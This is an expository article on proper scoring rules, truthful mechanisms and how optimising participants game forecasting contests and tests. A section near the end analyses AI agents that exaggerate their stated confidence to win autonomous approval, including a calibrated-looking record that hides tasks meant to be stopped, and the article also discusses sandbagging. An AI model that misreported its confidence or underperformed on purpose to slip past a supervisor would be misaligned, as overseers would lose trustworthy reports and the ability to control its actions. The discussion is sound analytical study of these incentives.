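# Gaming of Scoring Rules and Benchmarks by Optimising Agents

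## What a truthful scoring rule promises, and on what assumptions

A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a number from a forecaster's stated probability and the actual outcome. Meteorologists use scoring rules to rate weather forecasts, and experimental economists use them to pay people for reporting what they believe. A benchmark measures skill with a fixed set of tasks and a way of marking the answers, and people or computer programs compete for the best mark. Economists classify scoring rules and benchmarks, along with auctions and school admission systems, as mechanisms, which are sets of rules that turn participants' reports or actions into outcomes, payments or scores.

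A designer needs a mechanism because she cannot directly observe what she wants to know, whether a belief, a valuation or an ability. Participants know more about it than she does, and they usually know the scoring formula too. They may therefore find ways to raise their scores without forecasting better or being more able, which is called gaming the score. The usual defence is a theorem that participants do best by telling the truth under stated conditions. The theorems are sound, but their conditions concern people's motives, understanding and opportunities, which no proof can establish.

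### Two mechanisms that make honesty safe

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey explained why a bidder should bid what the object is worth to her (*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, 1961). Suppose that is 100. Her bid affects whether she wins, but not what she pays if she does. If she bids 90 and the best rival bid is 95, she misses a purchase that would have left her 5 better off; if the best rival bid is below 90, she pays what she would have paid anyway. If she bids 110 and the best rival bid is 105, she wins but pays 5 more than the object is worth to her. She never gains by bidding anything other than 100. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when truthful reporting is each participant's best choice under the assumptions of the model,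 and strategy-proof when truth is best whatever the others do, as it is here. A small change to the payment rule can remove this property. Vickrey also asked whether charging the third-highest bid would be better, and found that bidders should then bid above their values, by an amount that depends on what the others are doing.

Deferred acceptance is a procedure for matching students to colleges, which Gale and Shapley (1962) set out in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*. Each student ranks the colleges and each college ranks the students. Every student applies to her first choice. A college with 50 places keeps the best 50 applicants on a waiting list and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices. The college then picks the best 50 from its list and the new applicants, and this repeats until there are no more rejections. Places are given out only at that point, so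 a student risks nothing by putting an ambitious choice first. If that college rejects her, she applies to her second choice later but competes there on equal terms. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) states this argument more briefly. A student's menu is the set of colleges she could get by submitting some ranking, with everyone else's rankings fixed. Her own ranking cannot change the menu, and an honest ranking gets her the college on it that she likes best.

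Gale and Shapley proved that the procedure produces a stable assignment, in which no student and college would both prefer each other to what they got. According to Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, the honesty theorem came later, from Dubins and Freedman in 1981 and Roth in 1982. It covers only the side that applies. Roth gives a counterexample for the other side. Ann prefers North College to South and Ben prefers South to North, while North prefers Ben and South prefers Ann. If everyone is honest, both students get their first choice. But if North pretends that Ann is unacceptable, she applies to South, South drops Ben to take her, and North gets Ben. Roth's earlier paper, *The Economics of Matching*, showed that no procedure can always produce a stable outcome and also give everybody a reason to be honest. To gain from lying, though, North needed to know a good deal about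 the others. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) shows that a participant who knows nobody else's ranking has no risk-free lie, but that knowing three others' rankings can be enough to have one.

### Proper scoring rules

Propriety is the counterpart of strategy-proofness for forecasts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. A rule that gives a score of 1 if the outcome she called more likely happens, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. If she believes an outcome has a probability of 0.6, she gets the same expected score by reporting 0.51 or 0.99, so the designer learns only which outcome she thinks is more likely.

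A plausible scoring rule can reward dishonest reports. Suppose the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a report of *q* scores *q* if the event occurs and 1 − *q* if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 expects a score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if she reports 0.8, and 0.80 if she reports 1. Gneiting and Raftery show that the version of this linear score for continuous quantities has the same fault, "despite its intuitive appeal".

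The quadratic rule, which goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, removes the fault by squaring the error. In reward form it pays

1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens, and 1 − *q*² if it does not.

Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster actually believes. Her expected score from reporting *q* is then

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *q*²] = 1 − *p* + 2*pq* − *q*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*p* − *q*)².

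Her report *q* appears only in the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p* and negative otherwise. So her expected score is highest when she reports truthfully, and a misreport lowers it by exactly (*p* − *q*)². With *p* = 0.8, the expected score is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 for a truthful report, 0.83 for a report of 0.7, and 0.75 for a report of 0.5. Small misreports lower the expected score very little, and some experimenters suspect that this causes misreports in the laboratory.

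The logarithmic rule gives a score of log *q* if the event happens and log(1 − *q*) if it does not. It is also strictly proper, but it penalises extreme errors much more harshly. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity. A forecaster whose belief is *p* but who reports *q* lowers their expected score by *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a belief of 0.8 and a report of 0.7, this is about 0.026 using natural logarithms.

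These two rules belong to an infinite family, and each member can be described by a convex curve. Write *G*(*p*) for the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief *p*; for the quadratic rule above, *G*(*p*) = 1 − *p* + *p*². The expected score from a fixed report *q* is a straight line in the forecaster's belief *p*, and this line touches the curve *G* at *p* = *q*. If *G* is strictly convex (it bends upwards everywhere), the line lies below the curve everywhere else, so a forecaster expects to earn less from any report other than their true belief. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this picture to recover the rule from the curve. The heights of the tangent at the report, measured at *p* = 1 and *p* = 0, are the payments if the event does and does not occur. For the quadratic rule, the tangent at *q* has slope 2*q* − 1, and its heights at the two ends are the rule's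 payments, 1 − (1 − *q*)² and 1 − *q*².

Conversely, every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex function in this way, apart from some technical conditions on infinite scores. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) recounts that McCarthy stated a version of this result in 1956 without proofs. Savage proved one in 1971 for scores that take only finite values, and Gneiting and Raftery extended the result to very general kinds of forecast. A designer can therefore choose a convex function whose rule penalises errors heavily where they matter most to her and still gives forecasters a reason to report honestly.

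However, she has to use the resulting score unchanged. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. The divisor depends on what happened, so some outcomes get more weight than others. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. The benefit of exploiting this becomes negligible only when there are many independent forecasts.

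### The four assumptions

Every guarantee of this kind rests on four assumptions, though the theorems rarely list them together.

1. The participant maximises her expected score and cares about nothing else.
2. She can see that truth is her best choice, or believes it when somebody tells her.
3. She can only report. She cannot alter the outcome, the test items or the grader.
4. The score tracks what the designer wants over the whole range of results that participants can reach.

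If the score is a payment, maximising its expected value makes sense only for someone indifferent to risk. Suppose a forecaster's satisfaction grows with the square root of her payment, so each extra unit adds less than the last. If she believes an event has probability 0.8 and is paid by the quadratic rule, she does best by reporting about 0.74, because that narrows the gap between her good and bad outcomes. Experimenters can remove the effect of her attitude to risk by letting the score set her chance of winning a fixed prize.

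The fix does not help if the forecaster has a stake in the event. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, gives the example of Democrats and Republicans who report very different chances for the same election result. They may hold different beliefs, or hold similar ones and exaggerate. Suppose a voter thinks her party has an even chance of winning, but would enjoy the prize twice as much if it wins. Her best report is then 2/3, and she would choose the same bets as a voter who believes 2/3 and enjoys the prize equally either way. Organisers can also give forecasters a reason to misreport. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, observe that hardly anyone outside a laboratory pays forecasters their scores. Most organisers rank forecasters and reward the top ones, and a forecaster who wants to come first is no longer maximising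 her expected score.

The theorem identifies the best choice but does not guarantee that anyone will find it. Roth calls the original proofs of the honesty theorem for deferred acceptance difficult, and a school-leaver can hardly reconstruct them while filling in a form. She has to take somebody's word that honesty is safe. She may reasonably suspect that it will hurt her, because under other admission systems it would. Gale and Shapley wrote their paper partly about applicants who feared that naming a college as their third choice would damage their chances there. The algorithm that planners first proposed for matching American doctors to hospitals made honest ranking risky "in an obvious way", according to Roth, and they replaced it at the last minute before the first match in 1952.

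Vickrey already worried that participants might not be restricted to reporting. A seller could slip in a fake bid just under the top one to push up the price, so he suggested that a trustworthy third party hold all the bids and deliver them together. He found a worse case in which the seller's agent is corrupt. The agent and the top bidder show the runner-up the winning bid, pay him to keep quiet, and settle at the third-highest price. The proof of the theorem about bidding one's value is still correct, but the auction does not deliver what the seller wanted. The same problem arises in forecasting. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.8 expects to score 0.84 under the quadratic rule if she reports that belief. If she can control the event, she can report 1, make it happen, and score 1. A test-taker who can read the questions beforehand or edit the marks is in much the same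 position.

The assumption about what the score tracks is easier to overlook, since a proof of propriety can seem to cover it. In April 2005, the logarithmic rule caused problems in a forecasting contest, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. A forecast for a continuous quantity is a curve, and the score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the value that occurs. This works if any value on the line can occur. If the targets take only certain values, as Gneiting and Raftery explain, a forecaster can place very thin, very tall spikes on those values and raise her score without knowing any more about which of them will occur. The rule remained strictly proper for the continuous quantities in the theorem, but the contest applied it to targets that took only certain values. The error showed only at extreme forecasts, which a less determined competitor might never have tried. Gneiting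 and Raftery suggest scoring cumulative probabilities instead, or restricting forecasts to the values that can occur.

Such cases fit Goodhart's law, the general claim, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it to use it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

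### Mistakes and gaming

When an assumption fails, the participant may end up worse off, by making a mistake, or better off, by gaming. A mistake is a departure from truthful or optimal play that lowers her own expected payoff. Examples are a bidder in a second-price auction who bids less than the item is worth to her, and a student who leaves her favourite college off her list because she thinks she has no chance. Gaming means raising one's score or rank by means that do not improve what the designer set out to measure. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician who won the 2017 contest on the website Kaggle for predicting American college basketball results, described his method in an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote. He modelled each team's chance of winning each game, then modelled what his competitors were likely to submit, and searched for the submission most likely to finish in the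 top five. This was a sensible way to compete for a prize, but the organisers received forecasts optimised for a top-five finish rather than for accuracy, and Landgraf put part of his effort into predicting his rivals.

Explaining the rules more clearly should reduce mistakes, but it may also help someone who wants to game them find a gap. Some behaviour is neither a mistake nor gaming. A voter who overstates her party's chances, for example, lowers her expected score in exchange for something she values more. These cases can't be distinguished from a reported probability alone. A report of 0.7 could come from someone who believes 0.7, someone who believes 0.8 and was careless, or a cautious person whose belief is somewhat higher than 0.7 and who shaded it towards one half.

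### How to test the assumptions

A theorist can test a guarantee by dropping one assumption and working out the best response, as in Vickrey's third-price auction and Roth's example with two students and two colleges. This shows that a profitable deviation exists, but not how many people will find it or bother to use it.

Experiments can supply that, because the experimenter can control what the theory assumes. She can assign each bidder a value, or tell people what is in an urn before they forecast draws from it, and then compare the report with the truth. When she cannot assign the belief, she needs an extra measurement. Tsakas proposes one for people with a stake in the event. After a participant has reported the chance of a Democratic victory, the experimenter offers her a choice between two coin tosses involving her prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign. The first toss delivers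 both or neither, and the second delivers exactly one of them. A participant who would enjoy the prize more after a Democratic victory prefers the first toss, and by Tsakas's theorem that choice reveals that her earlier report was too high. The added question thus shows whether she overstated or understated the probability, but not by how much. Few experimenters have taken such steps. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, describe a gap between the large theoretical literature on eliciting beliefs, which stresses how strong its auxiliary assumptions are, and an equally large empirical literature.

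Real auctions, admissions and contests have the stakes and experienced participants that laboratories lack, and their records include tricks that no experimenter thought to allow. But the researcher seldom knows what a participant believed or wanted, so she has to look for choices that no plausible preference could explain, or for a participant who says openly what he did. Without Landgraf's interview, for example, an outsider who saw his winning probabilities would have had little reason to doubt that he believed them.

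## Theory: forecasters who are paid for rank or for influence

Many forecasters care less about their expected score than about other outcomes that depend on their reports, such as a prize for coming first or influence over what happens next. If they are fully rational, they should often misreport their beliefs, and in simple cases one can calculate by how much.

### Prizes for the highest score

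Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has probability 0.7, and an organiser gives a single prize for the highest quadratic score, breaking ties at random. If all ten report 0.7, each wins with probability 0.1. If one of them reports 0.8 instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which has probability 0.7, and her expected score falls by only (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. Even reporting 0.6 would improve her chances, since she would then win whenever the event doesn't happen, which has probability 0.3. The other nine have the same incentive to change their reports, and a report of 0.9 beats 0.8 if the event happens. But if all ten end up reporting 1, anyone who reports slightly less instead wins with probability 0.3. Whatever report all ten share, any one of them could raise her chance of winning by changing hers alone.

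In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed a contest between two forecasters predicting one event. In their model, as Witkowski and colleagues describe it, each forecaster cares about a mixture of her proper score and a bonus for beating the other. Forecasters who care about rank typically report probabilities more extreme than their beliefs.

Such a contest can make it impossible for the best forecaster to win. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice cannot win even though her forecast is exactly right. She can raise her chance of winning to one half by reporting 0 or 1.

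A slight misreport can win more often than an exaggerated one. Suppose three forecasters predict a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest wins. If all three report the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. According to Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster who switches to just under 0.5 wins almost half the time, while one who switches to 0 wins a quarter of the time.

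An organiser who only wants to average the forecasts might not mind gaming. Lichtendahl and co-authors found in 2013 that, in one standard model of what forecasters know, a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues reply that some other methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

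### Turning scores into lottery chances

No contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative for every forecaster. With *m* yes-or-no events there are 2^*m* possible sets of results, so there are only finitely many ways to divide them into those where a forecaster wins and those where she loses, but she can submit infinitely many different reports. Some two reports must therefore win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster who believes one of them has the same chance of winning if she submits the other.

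Witkowski and colleagues therefore use a lottery. With *n* forecasters and one event, forecaster *i* wins the prize with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where the scores come from a strictly proper rule with values between 0 and 1. These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. She cannot change the other forecasters' scores, and her chance of winning rises in proportion to her own, so she does best by maximising her expected score, which means telling the truth. As with any fixed prize, her attitude to risk makes no difference.

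In the example with ten forecasters, the one who reports 0.8 now wins with probability 0.105 if the event happens and 0.085 if it does not. Since she believes the event has probability 0.7, her overall chance of winning by her own estimate is 0.099, slightly less than the 0.1 she would have if she reported honestly.

A seemingly simpler rule, which gives each forecaster a chance of winning equal to her share of the total score, brings back the incentive to misreport because the total depends on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.5 and her only rival reports 1. With quadratic scores, she wins with probability 0.71 if she reports 0.5 and 0.74 if she reports 0.8.

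Some earlier truthful contests made honesty optimal only for a forecaster who treats her rivals' reports as fixed numbers that carry no information about the event. Witkowski and colleagues give an example of one such contest, in which an expert who believes the event has a probability of 0.8 competes against three less accurate forecasters. The rivals' reports determine how heavily the contest weighs her score. Since those reports tend to be higher when the event is going to happen, her score counts for more in that case, and she does best by reporting 0.843. The lottery above avoids this problem because her score always has the same weight.

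Keeping the contest truthful means that luck plays a large part in who wins. A forecaster's chance of winning can never exceed 2/*n*, so with ten forecasters even a perfect one loses at least four times in five. Some of this is unavoidable. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest picks the better forecaster more often than this one without sometimes favouring the worse one. A truthful contest of this kind also cannot rank people by the logarithmic rule, because that rule's scores have no lower limit.

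With many events, the organiser can reduce the role of luck by holding a separate draw for each one. The winner of a draw gets a point, and the forecaster with the most points gets the prize. However, honesty is optimal only if forecasters regard the events as independent, so that learning about one would not change their beliefs about another. A point matters only if it affects who comes first. If the events are related, like results in neighbouring constituencies on election night, the outcome of one is a clue to how close the forecasting competition will be. A forecaster should then tilt her report towards the outcome in which a point would matter more. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that the problem eases if forecasters see each result before predicting the next event, because they can take earlier results into account.

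The organiser also needs the events to be independent. If every event were a copy of the first, the organiser would learn no more about skill from a thousand events than from one, and no contest could reliably identify the best forecaster.

### How many events it takes

Frongillo and colleagues asked how many events an organiser needs to pick a forecaster who is nearly the best. They measure a forecaster's inaccuracy by the average squared gap between her beliefs and the true probabilities, and count a winner as good enough if her inaccuracy is within *ε* of the lowest. Witkowski and colleagues had proved that a number of events proportional to *n*² log *n* / *ε*² is enough in the separate-draws contest. Frongillo and colleagues reduced this to *n* log *n* / *ε*² with a tighter analysis of the same contest.

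They also showed that the contest cannot do much better as *n* grows. With one perfect forecaster and *n* − 1 terrible ones, the perfect forecaster wins each draw with probability 2/*n*, and each of the others wins with probability slightly below 1/*n*. Unless there are many draws, at least one of the terrible forecasters will probably finish ahead of her by luck.

To do better, Frongillo and colleagues gave up the guarantee that exact honesty is a forecaster's best strategy. Their alternative adds up each forecaster's quadratic scores and holds a single lottery, in which her chance of winning is proportional to exp(*η* × total score). This rule, called multiplicative weights, is standard in machine learning. The organiser chooses *η*, and a larger value favours the top scorers more strongly. When *η* is small, a change in a forecaster's score on one event changes her chance of winning almost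 in proportion, so she behaves almost as if she were maximising her expected score. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for *η* below 1/4, if a report is more than 4*η* away from her belief, some other report gives her a better chance of winning whatever her rivals do.

The table shows what their formulas give for 100 forecasters, a margin of 0.1 and a 10% risk of picking somebody outside it.

| How the organiser picks the winner | Honesty | Events that are enough |
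|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Assumed | About 1,400 |
| One draw per event, first analysis (Witkowski and colleagues) | Exact | About 16 million |
| One draw per event, later analysis (Frongillo and colleagues) | Exact | About 410,000 |
| Multiplicative weights (Frongillo and colleagues) | Within 0.01 of belief | About 150,000 |

The margin is loose, since a forecaster who is wrong by 0.3 on every event is within 0.1 of a perfect forecaster. Even so, none of the guarantees for strategic forecasters would have covered the basketball contest that Landgraf won in 2017, which had 442 entrants and the equivalent of only 2,278 yes-or-no events. The numbers of events that the guarantees require are sufficient but not necessary, and contests may work well with far fewer. The advantage of multiplicative weights is clearest in large contests, because the number of events it needs grows only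 with the logarithm of the number of entrants, as it would if everyone were honest.

One reservation is that Frongillo and colleagues assume forecasters would not change their beliefs if they saw their rivals' reports, the assumption that Witkowski and colleagues set out to avoid. Another is that forecasters may still put effort into modelling their rivals, as Landgraf did, because the rule is only approximately truthful. The organiser can make this less worthwhile by choosing a smaller *η*, but then needs more events.

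### When an ordinary contest is nearly honest

Simply rewarding the highest total score does not always make honesty the best strategy when there are many events, although it is often defended on the ground that it does. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example in which the best forecaster should understate what she knows.

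Suppose every event has a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7. One forecaster knows which, and the others don't, so they report 0.5 each time. If she reports 0.3 and 0.7 honestly, she beats the others as long as the less likely outcome occurs in fewer than 40% of the events. If she reports 0.4 and 0.6 instead, her expected score is lower, but she wins as long as it occurs in fewer than 45%. With 18 events, the change raises her chance of winning from 86% to 94%. Monroe and colleagues call this hedging. She is already ahead, so she gives up some of her expected lead to make it safer. A forecaster who is behind has an incentive to exaggerate instead, because a more variable score gives her a better chance of winning.

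Monroe and colleagues prove that in such cases no approximately truthful equilibrium exists, however many events there are, if the informed forecaster's advantage is large enough. It is less clear how much this matters, because the gain from hedging can be tiny. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 and there are 32 events, the informed forecaster loses fewer than one contest in a thousand by being honest. But she still has no reason to be honest, so an organiser who wanted her actual probabilities would not get them.

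They also find that two rivals will be nearly honest if each is quite uncertain about how the scores will turn out and thinks her chance of winning is roughly between 0.2 and 0.8. In a close contest, each small gain in score improves a forecaster's chance of winning by about the same amount, so maximising that chance is almost the same as maximising her expected score. Under these conditions, the largest misreport shrinks at a rate of about *m*^(−1/4) as the number of events *m* grows. However, if one rival is slightly better, a long enough contest will separate them and no longer be close, so the result suits contests of moderate length.

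The proof covers only two forecasters. In a larger field, each forecaster must beat the best of all the others, which again favours exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues note that winners of real contests have exaggerated. They suggest showing less on the leaderboard during a contest, because forecasters who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to misreport. They also conjecture that the highest-score rule may still tend to pick the best forecaster, even when forecasters misreport.

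### Forecasts that guide decisions

A forecaster may also want to influence the decision somebody makes using her report. She may want this even when she cares only about her score, because the decision affects which forecast the scorer can check.

Suppose a manager asks an expert how likely two projects are to succeed, carries out the one with the higher reported chance, and pays the expert a quadratic score for her forecast of that project. The expert believes project A has a 0.5 chance and project B a 0.1 chance. If she reports these chances, the manager chooses A, and her expected score is 0.75. If she reports 0 for A and 0.1 for B, the manager chooses B, and her expected score is 0.91. She earns more by steering the manager to the worse project because its failure is easier to predict.

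A decision scoring rule pays an expert for forecasts that a manager uses to choose between options. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main results. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this kind of manipulation is hard to avoid when forecasts determine the choice. Chen and co-authors showed in 2014 that the manager can restore honesty by committing to choose every option with some positive probability and dividing the score by the probability of the option she took. Suppose she takes the project that looks better with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. She pays the ordinary score divided by 0.95 in the first case and by 0.05 in the second. The expert's expected payment for the forecast of the less promising project is then 0.05 × (score / 0.05), which equals the score. The same holds for the other project. The expert's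 total expected payment is therefore the sum of two proper scores, whichever project the expert recommends, so the expert gains nothing by steering the choice.

Every option needs some chance of being chosen, because otherwise the expert could say anything about an option that the manager would never try. The manager must therefore sometimes carry out a project that she expects to fail, and the less often she does so, the larger the occasional payments become. According to Lovén and colleagues, Oesterheld and Conitzer found in 2020 that a manager who doesn't give every option a chance can truthfully elicit only the expected value of the recommended action.

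Scoring people's confidence in their own choices creates a similar difficulty. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) describes a student who answers a multiple-choice question and then states how likely her answer is to be right. A correct answer earns 1 point, and her stated confidence earns three times the quadratic score. Suppose she thinks two answers are equally likely and is sure that a third is wrong. If she picks one of the two and reports 0.5, she expects 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75 points. If she picks the answer she knows is wrong and reports 0, she gets 3 points.

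Pęski and Stewart show that a researcher can avoid this by choosing a payment that also rises with the student's chance of being right, but for some questions no such payment exists. Suppose a researcher pays students according to how many answers they get right on a test with several questions. Any additional payment that rewards them for honestly reporting their chance of reaching a fixed mark will give some students a reason to change their answers. They may sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. Pęski and Stewart point out that a well-known experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund created such an incentive. Subjects earned a bonus for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four, so those with little hope of winning the main prize could do badly on purpose and guess that they had come last.

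### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sometimes a forecast affects the event directly, without a manager choosing between options. A published forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money. Lovén and colleagues cite Oesterheld and co-authors, who studied such forecasts in 2023.

Here it is natural to call a report honest if it is correct once people have reacted to it. Suppose a report of *q* makes the probability of failure 0.2 + 0.5*q*. The only self-consistent report is 0.4, which makes the probability 0.4. Under the quadratic rule this report has an expected score of 0.76. But once the report's effect on the probability is included, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.1*q*, which is highest when *q* = 0. The forecaster does best by announcing that the bank cannot fail, even though it then has a 0.2 chance of failing. Her forecast is wrong, but it makes the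 outcome more predictable, which raises her expected score by more than the error lowers it.

If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the rule also rewards some more than others. A forecaster who could bring about a failure probability of either 0.5 or 0.1 by announcing it would expect a score of 0.75 from the first and 0.91 from the second. She therefore prefers the forecast that makes the bank safer, but she would be equally satisfied with a failure probability of 0.9, which also has an expected score of 0.91.

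### Confidence reports that earn autonomy

Lovén and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to AI agents that state their confidence before acting. A coding agent, for example, might say that it is 92% sure a change is correct, and its supervisor might let it proceed without review if the figure is high enough. In their model, the agent chooses an action with a probability *p* of success and reports a probability *r*. Its payoff is

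*w*_C × (its expected score for the report) + *w*_A × (the chance of approval given *r*) × (the value of the action).

The weights *w*_C and *w*_A measure how much the agent's payoff depends on accurate reporting and on acting without permission. A training process that rewards both can push the agent's reports in the same direction even if the agent isn't calculating anything.

Suppose the supervisor approves every report of at least 0.9, the value of the action is 1, and the agent's true chance of success, *p*, is 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, raising the report from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the agent's expected payoff from the scoring rule by 0.04 × *w*_C and adds *w*_A from approval, so the agent should exaggerate whenever *w*_A is more than 4% of *w*_C. If the two weights are equal, it should exaggerate however low its chance of success. If the chance of approval instead rises gradually with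 the report, the agent exaggerates by roughly *w*_A / (2*w*_C) times the value of the action times the slope of the approval rule at *p*, when *w*_A is small.

They derive what they call a trilemma from this model. An agent cannot always choose the most valuable action, always report its true chance of success and always get approval. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its chance of success exactly while the supervisor does not, and that for some tasks the most valuable action falls short of the approval threshold. Under a sharp threshold, the agent can achieve any two of these by asking for permission when it is unsure, exaggerating, or switching to a safer and less valuable action if one exists.

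The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest report below the threshold does not get approval. A supervisor who sets a threshold wants it to block some actions, so an honest agent's lack of full autonomy is no loss to her. The more substantial result is the calculation of how much an agent exaggerates when its payoff rewards approval. The supervisor cannot use the remedy of Chen and co-authors, because the agent values approval for its own sake and she cannot rescale that value as she could a payment. Lovén and colleagues instead propose commitment or a separation of roles, either of which gives up full autonomy.

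The model also covers only a single decision, but a supervisor who keeps records can compare stated confidence with actual success. By the paper's formula, about 600 observations are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 with error rates of at most 5%.

Such records do not always help, though. Forecasters usually count as calibrated if their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, but the trilemma requires the report to be right for each task. Lovén and colleagues point out that the impossibility can disappear under the usual definition. For example, an agent might succeed 99% of the time on half its tasks and 85% of the time on the other half, and report 0.92 for all of them. Its overall success rate is 92%, so its record looks perfect. But with an approval threshold of 0.9, it gets approval for every task, including the half that the supervisor meant to stop.

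## Theory: tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can produce a perfectly calibrated record, whatever the weather turns out to be. That discovery started a branch of economics about testing experts. A tester watches one sequence of outcomes and has to decide whether the forecaster knows the process behind it, meaning the probability of each outcome given what has happened so far. The tester doesn't know the process herself. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the subject "strategic hypothesis testing" because the hypotheses come from someone who wants them to pass the test.

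### Calibration without knowledge

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain every morning, and a tester compares each probability with how often it rained on the days he announced it. Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes this test in the long run. In 1998 Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass, on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, if he chooses his forecasts partly at random. Hart reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that many journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true", and that the paper was published seven years after its first version.

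The forecaster needs the randomness. If he followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Randomising prevents this as long as the opponent must choose the day's weather before seeing the forecast.

Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against such an opponent, whom he calls the rainmaker. The forecaster may use only *N* evenly spaced probabilities, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. His calibration error is the average gap between each probability and the frequency of rain on the days he forecast it, weighted by how often he forecast it.

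1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. He could work out the probability of rain each day and announce the nearest permitted figure. Rounding adds at most 1/(2*N*) to his error.
2. Luck adds something as well, because frequencies never match probabilities exactly. After *N*³ days, its expected contribution is at most 1/(2*N*), so his total expected error is at most 1/*N*.
3. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, applies to finite games between two players with opposed aims. If a player has a good enough reply to each strategy his opponent might use, he also has one randomised strategy that does as well against all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each move a third of the time breaks even against everybody.

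With ten permitted figures, 1,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 10 percentage points, and with twenty figures, 8,000 days are enough to guarantee at most 5. The proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists, but other researchers have found explicit strategies, some of which *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes as "extremely simple".

### From calibration to almost any test

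An ignorant forecaster can also pass most stricter tests, for much the same reason. Suppose ten horses run in a race, and the tester fails a forecaster if the horse the forecaster rated least likely wins. A true expert fails with probability at most 0.1, because the least likely of ten outcomes cannot have a higher probability than that. An ignorant forecaster who picks a horse at random and rates it least likely fails with probability 0.1, whichever horse wins.

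*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) sets out the general version. A forecaster's "theory" here means his set of probabilities covering every possible history.

1. The tester doesn't want to fail real experts, and she doesn't know the process. So she requires that anyone who announces the true process should pass with probability at least 1 − *ε*, whatever the process is.
2. Now imagine a game in which nature chooses the process, the forecaster chooses a theory, and the payoff is his probability of passing. If he knew nature's choice, he could announce it and pass with probability at least 1 − *ε*.
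3. By a version of the minimax theorem, he therefore has a random way of choosing a theory that passes with probability at least 1 − *ε* − *δ* against every process, where *δ* is as small as he likes.
4. Nature could choose a process that produces one particular sequence for certain. His random choice must do well against that process too, so it does well on every individual sequence.

The race has an *ε* of 0.1, and the forecaster's random choice is the draw of one horse in ten.

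When sequences are infinitely long, the minimax step needs extra conditions. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that it works for any test in which every pass becomes certain after finitely many outcomes, which includes all tests with a fixed deadline. For tests that may never finish, the main results concern prequential tests, which use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. Sandroni proved a general result in 2003, and several researchers extended it. Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) shows that an ignorant forecaster can pass every prequential test that meets a technical condition and that a true expert is certain to pass. Shmaya obtained exceptions only by using the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without describing them.

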